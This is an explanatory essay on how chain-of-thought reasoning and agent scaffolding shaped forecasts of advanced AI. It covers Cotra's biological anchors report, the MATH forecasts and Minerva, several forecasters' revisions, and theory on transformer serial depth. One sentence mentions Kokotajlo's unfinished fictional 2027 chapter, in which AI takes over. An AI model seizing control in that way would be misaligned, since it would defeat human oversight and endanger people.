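# How chain-of-thought reasoning and agent scaffolding shortened forecasts of advanced AI

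## What are chain-of-thought, agent scaffolding and an AI timeline?

Chain-of-thought reasoning and agent scaffolding are two ways to get more out of a language model than direct answers to questions. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. An agent scaffold is ordinary software that gives the model tools and calls it repeatedly, so that it can work through a task with many steps. An AI timeline is a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. Both techniques spread from 2022 on, and some forecasters cited them as a reason for moving their timelines earlier.

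### Tokens, training and use

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 300-word answer therefore takes several hundred runs. Each run does the same arithmetic with the model's parameters (the billions of numbers set during training), so each token gets roughly the same amount of computation whether the question is easy or hard.

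The parameters come from training. A developer shows the model text, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. OpenAI trained its 2020 model, GPT-3, on 300 billion tokens. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020), a report on when "transformative AI" might arrive, equates this with about 3,000 years of human reading.

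Researchers measure computation in FLOP, floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the computation a developer uses once to produce a model. For GPT-3 it was about 10²³ FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Inference compute is the computation needed each time someone uses the finished model. A simple network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter in each run. By that rule, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, needs about 350 billion FLOP per token, and its training took as much compute as about half a billion answers of 500 tokens. Letting the model write 5,000 tokens instead of 500 raises the inference compute by an order of magnitude, a factor of ten, without changing the training compute.

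### Written steps

In an invented word problem, a bakery fills 14 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 88 rolls in the morning and half of the remainder in the afternoon, and packs the rest in bags of five. How many bags does it fill?

If the model answers directly, the next token after the question has to be the 8. The multiplication, the subtraction, the halving and the division must all happen inside the run that produces it. A model that cannot manage this still outputs a number, and usually one of a believable size, such as 12. If the model writes steps first, the text might go: 14 × 12 = 168 rolls; 168 − 88 = 80; half of 80 is 40; 40 ÷ 5 = 8, so 8 bags. Now every run has only a small piece of the sum to do, because the earlier results are already in the text. (The best current models would get a sum this small right either way.)

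A user can get a model to produce a chain of thought by asking for step-by-step working or by showing it a few worked examples, neither of which changes the model's parameters. Developers train reasoning models, mostly by reinforcement learning, to produce long and useful chains of thought. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a check scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make the sort of reasoning that scored well more likely. *AI in 2025*, a review from the research organisation FAR.AI, dates prompted chain-of-thought to early 2022 and the work of Jason Wei, and extensive training for reasoning to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. Between those dates, "chain-of-thought" mostly referred to prompting. Google and Anthropic followed OpenAI with their own reasoning models, and DeepSeek's R1 was the first with openly available parameters.

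### Scaffolds and agents

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, uses "scaffolding" broadly to mean ways of adding to a model's abilities after training, typically without changing its internals. A scaffold is also called a harness. In one of BlueDot's examples, a person asks what to pack for a trip. The language model's training text stopped at some past date, so it doesn't include the weather forecast for the trip. With a scaffold, the exchange could run as follows.

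1. The scaffold calls the model with the question and a description of the tools on offer, among them a weather lookup.
2. The model outputs a request for the forecast for Lisbon, Friday to Sunday.
3. The scaffold, which is plain software, recognises the request, runs the lookup and adds the result (rain on Saturday, 14 degrees) to the text.
4. The scaffold calls the model again with the longer text. This time the model outputs a packing list with a raincoat in it, or else another request, perhaps for the traveller's calendar, and the loop goes round once more.

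An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many such rounds, acting through tools. The same loop can be used to write and test software if the model has a code editor and a way to run programs instead of the weather lookup.

Prompts, tools and scaffolds are post-training enhancements, which improve a finished model without repeating its main training run. Training for reasoning also starts from a finished model, but it changes the model's parameters and uses additional training compute, so it falls somewhere between these enhancements and a bigger training run. Researchers compare an enhancement with a bigger training run using its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. For example, if a tool raises a model's test score as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, its gain is five.

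### Dates for what?

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined milestone. People mostly quote its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached the milestone. The median doesn't show how widely the probability is spread. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast centred on the automation of coding, Eli Lifland gives a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo kept the model's median but moved probability towards both ends.

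The milestone matters at least as much as the median, and forecasters use several.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the best known of these terms and the least settled. It loosely means AI that matches humans at most cognitive work. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra says that futurists used to mean something very extreme by AGI, while venture capitalists tend to apply the word to something like GPT-5. The AI Futures Project has more or less given up the term. It cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median forecast was 2047 for unaided machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. These dates are 69 years apart, though most readers will think the two descriptions mean nearly the same event. Part of the gap must come from the wording of the questions, since the survey's results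 also differed greatly depending on whether it asked for the probability by a given year or the year at a given probability.

Transformative AI is defined by its consequences rather than by comparison with humans. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Cotra defined it as AI that raises economic growth to about ten times the prevailing rate. A very capable system could fall short of that threshold if firms were slow to adopt it.

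A third milestone is the automation of remote work. In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, Cotra, Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch each gave a median estimate of when AI could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote, whether or not it had actually replaced the workers. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. All three used the same definition, so the spread reflects real disagreement.

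The narrowest is the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. The company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project forecasts its arrival largely by extrapolating the time horizon. This measure, from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task, in hours of a skilled human's work, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If good enough data existed, Kokotajlo would prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

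An Automated Coder could arrive years before transformative AI. Lifland gives a 60% chance that superintelligence follows an Automated Coder in less than three years, which leaves a 40% chance that it takes longer or never arrives. Comparing his 2032 date for an Automated Coder with another forecaster's date for transformative AI also requires a forecast of the gap between the milestones, and the comparison is only as reliable as that forecast.

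### The biological anchors forecast

When chain-of-thought prompting appeared, the most elaborate AI timeline in circulation was in a 2020 report that Cotra wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The report treats computation as the bottleneck. It estimates how much training compute a transformative model would need with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford that much. Karnofsky, a senior colleague of hers, called this the best available method for a best guess in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, but granted that it had little history behind it.

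For the requirement, Cotra looks to biology, mostly to the human brain. Her main formula is

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much data as a person does in one second. Her central estimate is 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. D is the number of data points that training needs, which grows slightly less than proportionally with the number of parameters. H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. It is a property of training, unlike METR's time horizon. H is about a second for predicting the next word, but it might be months for a skill that takes months to learn.

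For example, suppose the goal is a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. Cotra sets H at one hour and F at 10¹¹ FLOP, and assumes 3 billion parameters, which require about 65 billion data points. Multiplying H, F and the number of data points gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at her 2020 prices.

She thought any value of H from one second to several years was plausible for a transformative model, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. So she split the brain-based estimate into three and added others based on different biological quantities. The weights are her probabilities that each estimate is roughly right.

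| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to about age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale model, H from a second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, H of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale model, H from 17 minutes to under two weeks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
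| Long horizon | Brain-scale model, median H of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% covers the chance that none of these would be enough.

*Grokking Bioanchors*, from Epoch AI, lays out the projected trends that determine when enough training compute becomes affordable. Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years, until it has fallen by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run rises fast until 2025, then doubles every two years up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms, and transformative AI is forecast for the year when effective compute passes the requirement. The forecast gave a 10% chance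 of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

This calculation left almost no room for gains made after training. It includes inference compute, as F, but uses it to represent the size of the trained model. Cotra notes that researchers can choose how many times per second a model runs, but fixes the rate at human speed, so in this calculation a smaller model cannot make up for its size by working longer on a hard question. The trend for algorithms came mainly from image recognition, where the training compute needed to match a 2012 system had fallen 44-fold by 2019. A prompt that makes a finished model solve twice as many problems would not change that figure.

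She did anticipate something like chain-of-thought, though. One reason she gave that H might be short is that people make long-range decisions by reasoning explicitly in words, in small steps. Developers could train a model on the small steps, chain them "over and over again", and then train the model to imitate the result of the whole slow process. This is close to a description of the reasoning models that appeared four years later. But she thought such tactics were more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. She wrote that a more accurate model would make short horizons more probable over time, but the published model kept their probabilities fixed.

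Evidence that short steps compose well would therefore shorten the forecast, because it supports the upper rows of the table, which require less compute. The requirement drops by about three and a half orders of magnitude from the medium to the short horizon. Under the post-2025 trends above, effective compute grows roughly 2.5-fold a year, so that drop equals about nine years of growth. Forecasters already disagreed about how much long-horizon training was needed before reasoning models existed. In *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo put his compute requirement a few orders of magnitude below Cotra's, partly because he expected a lot of short-horizon training and a little long-horizon training to be enough.

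Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts that chain-of-thought or scaffolding explains much of the error in Cotra's forecast. In his 2026 review, he argues that the jump in time horizons around 2024, when models began to use much more inference compute, was a change in something Cotra was not measuring, and was probably too small to matter on a scale of so many orders of magnitude. He blames the forecast's trend line for effective compute, which grew about 10.7-fold a year rather than the assumed 3.6-fold, mostly because training algorithms improved much faster than the image-recognition data suggested. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200, enough to bring the dates forward by years even without chain-of-thought or scaffolding.

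## Who brought their forecasts forward between 2022 and early 2024, and why?

Several people who publish AI forecasts moved their dates earlier between 2022 and early 2024. Most of them mentioned chain-of-thought or agents, but they usually gave more credit to larger models. Cotra comes closest to an exception, because her main revision concerned whether developers could get models trained on short tasks to do long ones.

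### A scenario from 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo expected chain-of-thought reasoning and agent scaffolding before they were in common use. In August 2021, while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, he published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a fictional history of the next five years of AI. He wrote it one year at a time, treating each finished year as fact when he started the next.

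In the story's 2022, programmers begin to combine prompts into "bureaucracies". A small bureaucracy might handle online shopping, and a larger one would call on it when a user types "Buy me a USB stick". By 2024, some bureaucracies have the model write notes to itself, because a single run of the model amounts to a snap judgement. The results are disappointing because the model gets distracted and its notes drift off topic and end in gibberish. In 2025, developers focus less on making models bigger than on running them longer before they answer, and they start to train whole bureaucracies by reinforcement learning. AI assistants become useful in 2026, though in the story this is also partly due to bigger models.

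In an Asterisk interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo says his notes to self were basically chain-of-thought and his bureaucracies were the same idea as today's agent frameworks. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits him with getting nearly everything right. The exceptions include a rise in AI propaganda that never came and expert-level play at the negotiation game Diplomacy, which he predicted for 2025 but AI reached in 2022.

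In a note he added after ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo said his median at the time of writing had been "something like 2029", without defining the milestone. In his unfinished chapter for 2027, AI takes over. He said his timelines had since shortened somewhat, mostly because of public information rather than what he had seen since joining OpenAI. In November 2023, his median for when 99% of remote jobs would be automated was 2027.

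Kokotajlo's dates moved by roughly two years, and a change of milestone may account for some of that. A small move makes sense because he already expected the techniques to work. He would have shortened his timeline when he formed that expectation, so he had less reason to shorten it again when they arrived. Any effect chain-of-thought had on his dates probably came mostly before 2022.

### The MATH forecast and Minerva

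Most forecasters did not expect this, and their surprise is best documented for MATH, a set of about 12,000 competition-style mathematics problems for middle-school and high-school students. Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley released the dataset in early 2021, and at least one person told the group that it was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

In August 2021, Steinhardt commissioned Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, to forecast the best score on the MATH benchmark. The best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, and a score above 50% only in 2025. Steinhardt thought even that pace was fast. On 30 June 2022, Google reported that its model Minerva had scored 50.3%.

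The result lay far out in the tail of the forecasters' distribution. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) finds little sign that they were simply bad at their job. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Eli Lifland, who took part and later joined Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without this limit. Minerva's score was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

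Google built Minerva by training PaLM, its general language model, further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. The prompt contained four problems with worked solutions, so the model wrote out steps of its own. Software then collected 64 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer, a method called majority voting. Voting helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so the wrong solutions scatter over different answers while the right ones agree. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) gives MATH scores for three sizes of model, which separate the effects of some of these techniques.

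| Version | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion parameters | 540 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| With mathematical training | 14.1% | 27.6% | 33.6% |
| With mathematical training and voting | 25.4% | 43.4% | 50.3% |

For the largest model, the mathematical training added about 25 percentage points and voting about 17. Size mattered too, but mostly in combination with them. Going from the smallest model to the largest added only about 7 points to plain PaLM, and about 25 once the model had both the training and the voting. Even so, the smallest model with both scored nearly three times as high as the largest with neither, although it had less than a sixtieth of the parameters. (The comparison is a little unfair to the largest model, which got much less of the extra training.)

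How much the written steps contributed is harder to tell, because the comparison doesn't include a version of Minerva that answers directly. PaLM apparently wrote steps too and still got only 8.8%, so steps alone were not enough. They may still have been necessary, since 64 answers would probably have added little if the model had merely guessed at each one.

Mathematical training helped much less on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. It raised the largest PaLM's score only from 56.5% to 58.8%, and voting then raised it to 78.5%. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) estimates that chain-of-thought added about 40 points to PaLM's score on this test, compared with 5 to 25 on others. Written steps and voting therefore accounted for nearly all the gains on easy problems, while on harder ones the model first had to learn more mathematics.

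Forecasters in the same contest also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects. They expected 57.1%, and DeepMind's Chinchilla reached 67.5%, again far in the tail of their distribution. Steinhardt attributes the progress on MMLU to better training, more compute and perhaps better data. Forecasters had therefore underestimated language models in general, and chain-of-thought explains at most the part of their error that was specific to mathematics. They overestimated progress on another test, which measures whether image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures.

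Steinhardt then made his own forecast for June 2023 and explained the factors behind it. One consideration was that Minerva's 62-billion-parameter version solved at least 68% of problems correctly in at least one of 256 attempts, but voting among the attempts picked the right answer on only 43%. A better way of choosing among them could close some of that gap. His median forecast was 73%, and the actual score was 69.6%, achieved by a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further.

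Steinhardt guesses where the improvement came from in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). He attributes about 11 points to GPT-4 being larger and better trained, and 8 points to further training on its own step-by-step solutions, filtered for those that reached the right answer. He subtracts one point because OpenAI used less mathematical text than Google had. He attributes GPT-4's 86.4% score on MMLU mainly to scale. These are one person's estimates, and OpenAI had published little about how it trained GPT-4. Still, they suggest that by 2023 even the gains from written steps came partly through training, and so were starting to merge with the gains from better models.

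Few people said how far Minerva's benchmark results moved their AGI forecasts. Lifland wrote that he would be thinking about what the results meant for his timelines. A mathematician who commented on Steinhardt's review was surprised at how little the forecast for the first AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had shifted on Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

### What a one-line prompt suggested about easy gains

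In a September 2022 essay, the pseudonymous writer porby based a forecast on results like these, giving a median of about 2030 for AGI. AGI here means AI capable enough to threaten humanity's future if people misused it or if its goals differed from ours.

porby begins the essay by noting that models like GPT-3 could do tasks such as writing working code and coherent stories, even though each run performs only a fixed amount of computation. Researchers then found that adding a sentence such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt noticeably improved the models' reasoning. porby concluded that if one sentence could help so much, the field had hardly begun to look for improvements, and that AGI might need no further breakthrough.

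The weak point in porby's argument is the inference from one easy gain to many more. Researchers can discover a prompt like this only once, and the easiest gains in a new field tend to come first, so a single example can't show how many remain. But porby had other examples. Researchers had recently found that smaller models trained on more text performed better for the same compute, which the field had taken years to check. Reasoning models, which arrived two years later, also support porby's argument because they came from developing the same idea.

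Even so, chain-of-thought accounts for little of the change in porby's date. Around 2008, porby would have guessed 2080 or 2090. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat human champions at Go, brought that forward to about 2050. The big revision came after GPT-3. It struck porby because OpenAI had done little more than make an existing design bigger. porby thought that if progress continued, timelines would have to shrink to around ten years. The essay also relies heavily on arguments about hardware. Quarterly revenue from Nvidia's data-centre chips had grown 25-fold in six years, and porby was more than 90% confident that existing hardware was already enough for AGI, given the right software.

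The essay also offers a consistency test for people with later forecasts. Someone who now expects AGI in 2080, and admits that recent progress surprised them, should have forecast a much later date before that progress. If they would never have accepted that date, something is wrong with their current forecast. The test is fair, but it applies to any surprising progress, not just chain-of-thought.

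### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

In spring 2023 the discussion turned to scaffolds. Within weeks of GPT-4's release that March, hobbyists published Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, two programs that ran the model in a loop to break a goal into subtasks and work through them. Seth Herd argued in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023) that such programs would "dramatically enhance the effective intelligence" of the models they ran.

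Herd first compares language models with people, who break problems into parts, check their progress and remember what they have already tried. Herd thinks these abilities are central to human intelligence. A language model answering a single question does little of this, so a scaffold that supplies it should help a lot. Herd's second argument is that scaffolds should be easy to improve, because BabyAGI took about three days to build and GPT-4 wrote all of its code. Every better model would also make the same scaffold more useful.

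Herd acknowledged that the programs could do little at that point, and called the claim a prediction about near-future progress. The claim is also hard to separate from GPT-4's abilities. Herd had long expected this kind of self-prompting to work, but was surprised by how easy GPT-4 made useful planning over several steps. Three days of work is good evidence that scaffolds are easy to write, but weaker evidence that they add much, because a loop around a model that makes frequent mistakes can be just as quick to build. Herd guessed that agents would fill the internet within a year but gave no date for AGI, and by late 2024 conceded that progress had been a bit slower than expected.

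### A revision that credits scale

Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who works on robotics, gave a much fuller account of his reasons in January 2024, when he revisited a forecast he had published in August 2020. He defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds humans at almost all (at least 95%) economically valuable work. In 2020 he gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, and in 2024 he moved that date to 2028. He kept his 50% date at 2045 and his 90% date at 2070.

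Irpan moved only the early end of his forecast because he was weighing two possibilities. If scaling up current methods was enough, AGI would not take very long. If scaling stopped working, researchers would need new ideas, which could take decades. The evidence since 2020 had made the first possibility more likely, but he hadn't ruled out the second.

He also guessed in 2015 that compute and algorithmic ideas would each contribute half of the progress towards AGI. By 2020 he had moved to 65% compute and 35% algorithms, and by 2024 to roughly 80% and 20%. He calls chain-of-thought, which is one of these algorithmic ideas, especially influential, and says that getting more out of language models still depends on ideas. But he lowered the share he gave to ideas over the period when chain-of-thought spread.

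Irpan says he had missed a different post-training enhancement. In 2020 he had expected that getting a next-word predictor to follow a user's intent would be very difficult, but developers did it by training the model a little further on examples of instructions and good responses. OpenAI found that a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained this way, did better than a 175-billion-parameter model without that training. That finding helped make ChatGPT possible, and ChatGPT brought in customers and investors, whose money paid for more scaling. Irpan had described such a cycle of products and funding in 2020 as the best case for early AGI, but had thought it unlikely.

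Irpan was also fairly confident that search, another way of using inference compute, would eventually work. In search, a program tries many possible continuations before it picks one, as AlphaGo had done. This takes a lot of compute. For each board game that DeepMind's later system MuZero learned, 1,000 chips played practice games and only 16 did the training. Irpan saw search as a fallback if better uses for compute ran out, not as a reason to change his median.

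### What three forecasters expected of agents

By the time of their November 2023 dialogue, *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil were all considering agents in their forecasts. Their median forecasts for the time until 99% of remote jobs could be automated were still 4, 13 and 40 years, respectively.

Kokotajlo expected agents to drive the last stage of progress. He pictured a million copies of something like Auto-GPT doing AI research in parallel, 10 to 100 times faster than people could. He accepted that agents made a lot of mistakes, but thought this wouldn't matter much if they learned to notice and recover from them. Another reason he gave a date as early as 2027 was his low estimate of the training compute required. He had come to doubt that the human brain was a good guide to how much was needed.

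Cotra's forecast had moved much closer to his. In August 2022 she brought her median for transformative AI forward from 2050 to 2040, and the 13 years she gave in the dialogue implies about 2036. She says her biggest change was to treat language models trained on short tasks, "plus tinkering", as the default route to transformative AI. In 2020 she had seen this as one route among several, and had thought developers might need costly long-horizon training to give a model the human ability to learn unfamiliar skills. She still thought models were poor at this, but that developers could work around the weakness, for example by having an agent reason aloud about what it should learn from its experience and store the result in an external memory.

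That revision was at least partly about chain-of-thought and scaffolding. Cotra says it was closely tied to her new focus on when AI could replace machine-learning engineers, because she expected very fast progress after that. Engineers' work is close to what developers can train models on directly, so an AI could do it without a human's general ability to learn.

Cotra gave several reasons for not going as far as Kokotajlo. ARC Evals, since renamed METR, had found that agents "fell over" on tasks such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet. Useful products had also arrived about two years later than she had expected. Kokotajlo agreed that he had been wrong about the timing of products, and had expected companies to pursue the fastest route to AGI more energetically than they did. He thought the error should shift forecasts by a few years, while Cotra took it as a reason to spread her probability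 over a much longer period.

Erdil expected agents to be useful but to keep failing in odd ways. He thought that in ten years they might still lose coherence over long chains of thought, fail to debug complicated code, or lack a sense of which research directions were promising. He had also heard that GPT-4 could barely play tic-tac-toe. More fundamentally, he gave only a 50% chance that compute-based models of AI progress had captured most of what matters. He would have roughly agreed with Cotra if they had, but otherwise he saw no clear path to AGI and expected a long wait. He said he would move substantially towards the others' views if he saw an AI become decent at an unfamiliar type of video game after about an hour of practice.

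Near the end, Kokotajlo sketched a fast scenario, and each of them estimated how likely AGI by 2027 would seem after each stage.

| If this had happened | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a model better than GPT-4 that can also use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: its developer trains it to work as an agent, and it becomes popular | 65% | 37% | 12% |
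| Early 2025: a bigger model in a better scaffold | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: an agent that keeps learning from its customers' tasks, and that millions treat as a co-worker | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: an AI that does nearly all of its developer's research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

The stages are vague, as Cotra and Erdil both complained, and the answers were quick guesses. Still, they show that Erdil didn't dismiss agents. A popular trained agent would have doubled his probability, and measured in odds that is a slightly larger update than Kokotajlo's. The three differed mostly in where they started. Kokotajlo began at even odds, and Erdil at about one in sixteen, for reasons that had little to do with chain-of-thought or scaffolds. (Later commenters noted that progress soon outran Erdil's median scenario.)

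### Was it the techniques or the models?

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, while these forecasts were changing. Anyone who became more impressed with AI during those months had several reasons. The effect of the 2023 agents is especially hard to separate from that of the models, since Auto-GPT would have attracted little interest without GPT-4.

Surveys by the research group AI Impacts cover many AI researchers, so they offer a rough check on the forecasts of the handful of people who write about timelines. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the summer of 2022 and 2047 in October 2023. The median date for the full automation of all occupations moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey.

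The first chain-of-thought papers had been out for months by the summer of 2022, and researchers are the people most likely to have read them, yet their forecast was only one year earlier than it had been in 2016. The 13-year shift came in the period that included ChatGPT and GPT-4. This timing suggests that better models, and the experience of using them, contributed more to the shift than chain-of-thought reasoning did. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Auto-GPT came out in the same period and some researchers may have first taken step-by-step reasoning seriously when they saw ChatGPT do it.

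The reasons forecasters give may also understate how much these techniques contributed. A forecaster who says GPT-4 changed their mind is reacting to a model whose performance came partly from writing out steps. Steinhardt estimates that writing out steps accounted for close to half of the improvement on MATH between Minerva and the further-trained GPT-4. But he attributes almost all of the improvement on MMLU to scale, and most of the forecasters here had wider abilities in mind than competition mathematics. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, explicitly gave such techniques a large share of the credit, but he published his forecast in June 2024, slightly after this period.

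Some forecasts barely moved, including Irpan's median and those from a tournament that ran through 2022, in which superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) and AI experts predicted 2024 scores on the MATH benchmark. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile was only 55%, because they had missed the Minerva result. They later raised their forecasts, but in August 2023 Metaculus still gave a 25% chance that the 2024 score would exceed their revised 95th percentile, and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts'. A 95th percentile implies a 5% chance of a higher score.

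Disappointment with the techniques also pushed some expectations back. Herd attributed the slow progress of agents partly to chain-of-thought working less well by default than expected. People seldom write down their full reasoning, so ordinary training text has few examples of it. Models got much better at it only after developers trained them specifically to reason. Agents also struggled to read web pages until models could process images of them. Herd still expected AGI soon. Kokotajlo's forecast date also seems to have moved slightly later during 2024, by less than a year.

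## Why can a model do more when it writes out its steps?

A model can do more when it writes out its steps because each token it writes gives it another run, which can build on the results of earlier runs. In a single run, the model can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence. If a task needs a longer sequence, the model can't do it in a direct answer, however much it knows.

### The limit on a single run

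Nearly all language models are transformers, a neural-network design that passes text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer takes the output of the layer below, mixes in information from earlier positions in the text, and passes the result up. A layer does a great many calculations side by side, so a run can involve billions of operations. But a result from the top layer can't return to the bottom layer within the same run. It can only get there through the text: the model outputs a token, and the next run reads it in at the bottom. (Later runs can also reuse the internal values of earlier runs, but each layer only has access to values from below it, so this doesn't make the sequence any longer.)

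*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates this limit for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The paper counts the longest sequence of basic operations, such as adding two numbers, between one token and the next. This sequence is at most 4,490 operations long for the model with 1 billion parameters and at most 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times the parameters, but its upper limit is only 2.6 times as high. Writing 1,000 tokens, by contrast, can lengthen the sequence up to a thousandfold.

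These operations are much smaller than steps of human reasoning, and a single layer performs many of them. So the figures don't show how many reasoning steps fit in one run.

### A chain of swaps

Suppose five books stand in the order A B C D E, and someone swaps two at a time. The task is to find their final order.

| Step | Swap the books in positions | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
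| 2 | 2 and 3 | C A B D E |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | C A E D B |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | D A E C B |
| 5 | 2 and 5 | D B E C A |
| 6 | 3 and 4 | D B C E A |

A model that writes this table needs only the previous line and one swap to produce each new line, so the text serves as its working memory. A model that answers directly has to work out the last order from the first within the run that produces the answer.

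The model could take a shortcut by working out the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2, of 3 and 4, and of 5 and 6 at the same time, then merging the three results in two more rounds. That takes three rounds instead of six, and 128 swaps would take only seven. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while a model's number of layers is fixed, so any given model will fail on a long enough list.

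*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured where this happens in small transformers trained on a similar task, in which each item on a list rearranges five objects in one of 60 ways. Without written steps, a model with two layers could follow about 8 rearrangements, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. Models that wrote down the running result after every rearrangement got every list right, up to the longest tested, 128 rearrangements.

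The researchers then let these models write their steps as usual, but replaced the steps with filler before the final answer. Accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing among 60 possibilities. The models therefore needed the results in the text, and the extra tokens alone didn't help.

### What the theorems prove

Theorists have proved general versions of this argument. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) study which problems a transformer with the best possible parameters could solve, depending on how the number of written steps grows with the input length, n.

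| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that suit massively parallel computation, which probably excludes long chains of rearrangements |
| In proportion to log n | At most slightly more, and probably not whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets |
| In proportion to n | Anything that requires keeping track of a fixed number of possible states, such as the 120 orders of five books |
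| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for a feasible problem |

The results in the last two rows rely on showing how a transformer could imitate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. Each token the model writes records what the machine wrote in one step and which way it moved along its memory. To find what is stored at a given place in memory, the model looks back for the latest token that changed it. A computation of a million steps therefore takes about a million tokens.

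"Probably" in the table marks results that depend on conjectures about how hard certain problems are. Most computer scientists believe these conjectures, but nobody had proved them when the paper came out. The positive results also assume an idealised transformer. Its attention, the mechanism that looks up earlier positions, gives equal weight to the positions it selects and none to the rest. It uses slowly increasing numerical precision as the text gets longer, and its layers rescale their inputs in a slightly unusual way.

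*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes more realistic arithmetic, with a fixed number of digits and rounding after every operation. It proves that with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. In the proof, each step computes one gate's output and writes it down for later steps to use. Without written steps, the same kind of transformer can't tell whether a long enough string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones. This impossibility result doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. The positive result makes the generous assumption that the model can have different parameters for each input length, while a real model has to handle all lengths with one set.

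Later research has supported this picture. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that essentially all known results put transformers without chain-of-thought in the same limited class. With an unlimited number of chain-of-thought steps, transformers can carry out any computation.

### Able to express, able to learn

The positive theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but they don't show that training will find them, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out in their conclusion.

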